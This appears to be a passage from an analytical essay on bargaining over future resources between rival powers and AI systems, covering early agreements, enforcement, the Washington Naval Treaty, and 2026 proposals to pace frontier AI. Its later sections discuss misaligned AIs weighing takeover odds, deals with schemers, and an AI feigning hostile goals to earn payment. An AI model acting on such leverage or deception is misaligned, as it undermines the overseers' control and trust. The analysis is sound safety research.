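### Why agreement may be easier early

Two sides may accept fixed shares more readily before they know which will be stronger. Suppose one side will develop better military technology and would then win 80% of the time with equal spending, but nobody knows which. In the earlier example with these odds, a split by power left the stronger side with 64 units and the weaker side with 4. Before they find out, each side expects 34 units on average from that split, so both prefer equal shares worth 50. Once they know, the stronger side prefers the split by power.

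In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar reasoning to propose that companies promise to share with all of humanity any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise costs a company almost nothing while its profits are very unlikely to reach the threshold, but would be expensive if they already had.

Forethought applies the argument to an example in which the United States and China each start with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will dominate the world and control 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1. Both dislike risk and value each tenfold increase in resources equally. If each has a 50% chance of dominating, the gamble is worth only as much to them as a guaranteed 100 units, so a deal that gives each 5,000 is far better for both.

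As one side pulls ahead, the least it will accept rises and the gain from an agreement shrinks:

| Leader's chance of dominating | Least the leader accepts | Least the other side accepts | Left over to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The leader would still accept an equal split at 90%, but not above about 92%.

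Waiting reduces the expected gain even when one side already leads. Suppose the leader's chance is 80% today and next year's news is equally likely to move it to 70% or 90%. Agreeing today leaves 8,409 units to divide, compared with an average of 7,685 if they agree next year. The leader might still want to wait, because good news would strengthen its bargaining position, but the trailing side can offer it some of the units preserved by agreeing now.

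Much of the benefit of agreeing early depends on the AI systems disliking risk. If a system values its millionth galaxy as much as its first, it values a 50% chance of everything as much as a guaranteed half. It then gains nothing from the greater certainty of an early deal, although it still gains from avoiding war and an arms race.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists power-sharing agreements among the measures that people can't leave for an aligned superintelligence to work out later. Existing proposals would mostly divide wealth among people, not between AI systems. Forethought imagines a government giving every citizen a tradeable claim to a fraction of some stars. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give every American a direct stake in AI-driven growth, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI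 calls for New Deal-scale policy overhaul to prepare America for superintelligence*. Such a fund could make Americans less worried about which company wins, but it wouldn't reassure China or a misaligned AI.

### When an equal split survives without enforcement

An early agreement is of little use if the side that pulls ahead can ignore it. If nobody enforces an equal split, a side that has already armed gains by breaking it whenever it expects more than 50 units from a war. As calculated earlier, if a war would destroy 40 of the 100 units, the side needs a chance of winning above about 83%. If a war would destroy only 10, it needs a chance above 50/90, or about 56%.

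How large a lead in arms produces those odds depends on decisiveness:

| Units a war would destroy | Break-even odds | Lead in arms needed if decisiveness is 1 | Lead needed if decisiveness is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Any lead | Any lead |
| 10 | 56% | 1.25 times | 1.08 times |
| 25 | 67% | 2 times | 1.26 times |
| 40 | 83% | 5 times | 1.71 times |
| 50 or more | None | No lead is enough | No lead is enough |

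An equal split could therefore last a long time if war were very destructive and luck often decided it. But if AI systems could fight with cyberattacks that left most chips and factories intact, a lead of a few percent might be enough to end the agreement.

Unequal shares shift the range of odds over which the agreement holds, but they don't widen it. If a war would destroy 40 units, an equal split holds as long as side 1's odds of winning are between 17% and 83%, while a 60-40 split in side 1's favour holds between 33% and 100%. If a war would destroy 10 units, the range is only 11 percentage points wide, so the agreed shares have to be very close to the real balance of power.

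Uncertainty about future strength makes agreeing on shares harder. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, models a government that offers rebels part of a country's resources. A random shock then changes the rebels' strength, both sides see the result, and either can start a war. When the possible shocks are small, the government offers enough to keep the peace whichever shock occurs, and it offers more as the possible shocks get larger. Once they pass a certain size, it offers much less and accepts a risk of war.

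For example, suppose one side offers its rival a share of 100 units. A war would destroy 40 of them, and there is a one in four chance that the rival will turn out to be strong. If a strong rival would win 60% of the time and a weak one 40%, an offer of 36 units guarantees peace and leaves the first side with 64. Offering 24 would risk a war and leave the first side with 63 on average, so it makes the safe offer. If the odds are instead 80% and 20%, the safe offer is 48, which leaves 52. Offering 12 leaves 69 on average, even though it leads to war a quarter of the time, so the first side takes the risk.

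Inspections that reduced the uncertainty could therefore prevent a war. But Taylor finds that once a side prefers to make a safe offer, further monitoring adds nothing. Two AI systems might need to know each other's strength only well enough to rule out a large surprise.

### Why a few weapons can help

As explained earlier, an equal split is fragile if neither side has weapons, but a small stock on each side can deter an attack. Suppose a war would destroy 40 units and each side openly keeps half a unit of arms. An attacker's best option is to build up to about 5 units. It would then win 91% of the time and expect about 54.5 units, or 50 after subtracting the 4.5 it added to its arms. That is no more than it gets by keeping the agreement. If a war would destroy only 10 units, each side needs to keep 10 units of arms for the same protection. Each would then net 40, still much more than the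 25 it would get from a split by power.

These holdings have to be visible, since a side that wrongly thinks its rival is unarmed will not be deterred. They also have to come in amounts small enough to be safe. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) gives a country's first nuclear weapon as an example of a capability that changes the odds suddenly. If two AI systems could each keep only a decisive weapon or nothing, they could not agree to each keep a small stock.

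### Snapshots, projections and limits

The sides could agree on a rule for setting their shares instead of fixed numbers. For example, they might divide everything according to the chips each has on a particular date. If that date is in the future, the sides will race to build up before it. If they agree today that their odds in a year will determine their shares, each arms to 25 units by the deadline, just as it would before a merger.

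Basing shares on what each side held at a past date avoids this, because neither side can change what it held then. It requires reliable records, and each side will argue for the date that suits it best. It also sets a precedent for rewarding what each side already has. If two sides think there is a 20% chance that a future agreement will reward whatever they have by then, each has a reason to arm to 5 units now.

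Projections of future strength could persuade a rising side to sign early (see the discussion of immediate mergers). But a side can often influence the evidence used in the projections. If a forecast gives extra weight to power stations under construction, each side can start building ones it doesn't need. To prevent this, the forecast would have to use only facts that neither side can change.

The sides could also limit what each may acquire and divide the prize later. If each may have only 5 units of arms and they later split the prize by their odds, each nets 45. However, a tighter limit makes cheating more tempting. A side that secretly adds one unit of arms gains about 2.4 units of the prize when both have 10, but about 4.5 when both have 5. Dividing half the prize in advance would cut that second gain to about 2.3. Limits therefore work better when combined with fixed shares.

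| What two equal sides agree | Arming by each side | Each side nets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, fixed now | 0 | 50 | A side that pulls ahead may break the agreement |
| Shares based on power at a past date | 0 | 50 | Each side wants a different date |
| Shares based on power in a year | 25 | 25 | The sides race until the date |
| A limit of 5 units each, then a split by power | 5 | 45 | Secret arming gains a lot |

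Limits may also prevent an attack by a declining side. In the earlier example of preventive war, a side attacked because its odds were about to fall from 60% to 40%, but it would have tolerated a fall to 55%. The rising side could give up enough weapons to keep the other side's odds at 55% or higher. Chadefaux proves that states never fight in a two-period model where they know each other's strength and can trade military capabilities as well as territory.

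The result is less secure when the same assets provide both power and wealth. A company that gives up chips also loses revenue, whereas a country can scrap a missile without becoming poorer. Chadefaux finds that war can then occur if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side, because the rising side refuses to make large sacrifices now. A company under pressure from investors might behave that way. Agreements also become harder with more than two players, since a side that disarms to reassure one rival may become vulnerable to another.

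### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows what can happen when countries base limits on their existing strength. After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had announced that it would build one "second to none", and Japan was also expanding its fleet. Chadefaux describes serious tension between Britain and the United States, although the two never went to war.

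The treaty allowed Britain and the United States the same total tonnage of battleships, Japan 60% as much, and France and Italy a third as much each. The American negotiators had proposed basing the limits on existing strength, including partly built ships. Britain still had a larger navy than the United States but accepted equality because American wealth would soon have allowed the United States to overtake it. The limits therefore reflected both existing strength and expected growth.

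The United States benefited from having started to build battleships, because it got equality with Britain in return for scrapping unfinished ones that it would otherwise have completed. According to Chadefaux, the agreement required destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. All the work that had gone into them was wasted, much as the models predict when arms matter mainly for bargaining.

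One dispute was about which ships counted. Japan had put the battleship *Mutsu* into service a few weeks before the conference opened, but the American negotiators classed it as unfinished and wanted it scrapped. Japan refused, so to restore the balance the negotiators agreed that the United States could complete two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones. The dispute shows how much an asset can be worth when it is completed just before holdings are counted, although Japan had ordered the *Mutsu* years earlier and was not racing to meet the conference date.

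The treaty ended the competition in battleships for more than a decade. But it did not limit the total number of cruisers, and the navies competed to build those until another treaty restricted them in 1930. Japan later gave notice that it was leaving the system, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. An agreement that counted only AI chips could similarly shift the competition to software, weapons or alliances.

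### Enforcing the shares

Two great powers have no stronger authority to hold them to an agreement. Forethought suggests that they could grow in proportion to each other, so that neither gets far enough ahead to benefit from breaking the agreement. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. They might also agree to limit their defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the missile defences of the United States and the Soviet Union, so that each remained vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons and had less to gain from attacking.

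Each side could also put an AI system in charge of punishing violations, including those by the side that built it. The other side would have to check that the system worked this way, which might be as hard as checking for secret weapons.

A third possibility is an enforcer that both sides build together, like Consensus-1 in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Forethought describes an impartial military controlled by AI systems that must uphold the agreement. Any enforcer strong enough to restrain two great powers would be extremely valuable to capture. Forethought is hopeful that joint design could make an AI enforcer hard to tamper with, but nobody has tested such a system, and the sides would need it early, when they have the least experience.

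Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI lab. If the lab stayed ahead, neither country would have to fear that the other was secretly building something better. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, similarly put French and German coal and steel, which both countries needed for war, under a common authority. Chadefaux points out that the authority could fine members but not force them to obey. It could, however, give early warning if one started to rearm.

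The sides might also use chips that report what they are running and stop working if either side breaks the agreement. Such chips make small secret stockpiles more dangerous. Suppose each side has 100 verified chips, and one side also has 5 hidden ones. If the side with hidden chips breaks the agreement, all the verified chips stop, leaving it with 5 working chips and its rival with none.

A small open reserve of ordinary chips would reduce this danger. If decisiveness is 1 and a war would destroy 40 of the 100 units, a reserve of 1.25 chips on each side keeps the cheater's odds at or below 83%. If a war would destroy only 10 units, each side needs a reserve of 20. The sides therefore have to estimate how many hidden chips their inspectors might miss before deciding how large a reserve to leave outside the system.

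### Promises to misaligned AI systems

Humans could offer a misaligned AI system a share of resources in return for not trying to take over. The share they would need to offer depends on the AI's chance of success. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that values every unit of resources equally and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources. It might then use those resources to seize the rest, or it might not believe that humans would give it so much.

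The AI needs an even larger offer if it doubts that humans will keep their promise, as the rival did when it feared humans would misuse their control of a joint successor. If the AI thinks humans are only 50% likely to keep their promise, no offer is large enough.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* therefore focuses on misaligned systems too weak to have a good chance of taking over. An AI with a 2% chance of takeover and 50% confidence in human promises would accept any promised share above 4%. In exchange, it could help its developers stop more dangerous systems built later. An AI that disliked risk might accept much less.

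Even small promises are hard to make believable. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that AI systems are in a weak position to judge what humans tell them, because humans have so much control over them. Developers also routinely lie to them in tests, so an AI that receives a generous offer may reasonably suspect another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* builds on a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Finnveden that companies publish rules about when they will tell AI systems the truth. These rules help only if the AI believes the company has really adopted them.

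Salib and Goldstein have argued that the law should let AI systems own property and make contracts. An AI could then sue a company that broke a contract, but it might not trust human courts to rule against humans when the stakes were high. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a scheme, suggested by the law professor Gabriel Weil, that does not require AI systems to sue anyone. The AI would agree to be safe and useful for a fixed period, such as two years, and humans would pay it later if they could verify that it had complied. This depends less on courts deciding unfamiliar cases in an AI's favour and more on particular people keeping their promises.

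These deals do not require anyone to settle whether AI systems are conscious. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research argues that an AI only has to act as though it can make deals. If it changes its behaviour in response to an offer, the deal can work.

### Who could sign

A company can promise an AI some of its own money, but it has no authority to give away part of outer space. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is mainly about deals that developers, safety researchers or independent funders could start without waiting for governments. These smaller deals are easier to make, but they would hardly satisfy a system that expected a substantial share of the universe.

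Governments have more authority, though no government represents all of humanity. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, so an agreement between the United States and China to divide it would conflict with the treaty. Such an agreement could also keep the peace between the two countries by taking from everyone else. In 1772, Russia, Prussia and Austria avoided a likely war by dividing up part of Poland. Chadefaux uses this as an example of successful bargaining over power, though Poland lost land as a result.

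Individuals could lose out as well. Forethought gives the example of Russia, which gave its citizens vouchers for shares in national wealth in the 1990s. Most people, struggling with high inflation, sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. People who received claims to distant stars might also sell them too soon for too little. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can sign away, perhaps to 10%, and cancelling deals that people turn out to have badly misjudged when they made them.

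Time limits would also make mistakes less permanent. An agreement might cover only the resources that people could use within 20 years, with new talks near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if the new terms will depend on power, the sides have a reason to race for power before the review.

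Some of the parties also don't exist yet. An unbuilt AI system can't sign an agreement, and its developers can't sign for it if they don't know what it will want. They could try to train it to honour the agreement, but if they could do that reliably, they could probably also train it to be aligned. Otherwise, once the new system exists, it would have to gain more from keeping the agreement than from breaking it.

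Humans could still commit in advance to giving a fixed share to any misaligned system that revealed its goals and cooperated, however powerful it was. The system could accept once it existed. Extra weapons would not increase its share, so the commitment would give it no reason to build them unless it expected to force humans to renegotiate.

Promises like this may still reward threats. If humans pay AI systems only because the systems are dangerous, an AI can earn more by becoming more dangerous, and a system with harmless goals might pretend to have hostile ones. Paying for useful help avoids some of this problem. An AI that warns its developers about a flaw in their security is worth paying whether or not it could have attacked them. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* suggests promising AI systems whatever harmless things they want in the long term. That restriction would keep payments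 from going into weapons, but it would also make the offer less attractive to an AI that wanted something harmful.

### Limits on AI capability proposed in late 2026

The closest real steps limit how quickly companies build more capable AI, but they don't divide anything among the companies. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies slow down enough for safety work to keep up. The plan had three parts: outside evaluators working inside each company with employee-like access, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whether or not other companies did. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would add speed limits to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight.

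OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. He published OpenAI's own scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

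Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed because careful companies would otherwise fall behind, and says its own pause in September hurt its competitive position.

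In Anthropic's reply of December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called the perplexity measure an excellent research tool but wrote that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Companies that had reached a limit on perplexity could therefore keep improving their models at that stage, much as the naval powers moved from battleships to cruisers.

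In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared publicly downloadable models with the same perplexity. Their scores on a broad index of AI capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (likely range 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, limiting perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the figure would transfer directly, especially if companies had no other way to improve their models.

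The proposals also raise the question of who should decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. A limit at that point could preserve the leader's advantage, much as basing shares on a snapshot of existing strength would.

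Talks between the United States and China have gone less far. The two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In his second essay, Amodei welcomes later steps by the White House towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to define which threats would justify slowing down and to treat research on controlling AI as a public good. But neither the dialogue nor the companies' proposals would fix anyone's share of future resources, so a side that expected resources to be split later according to power would still want to go into the split with as much compute as the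 limits allowed.
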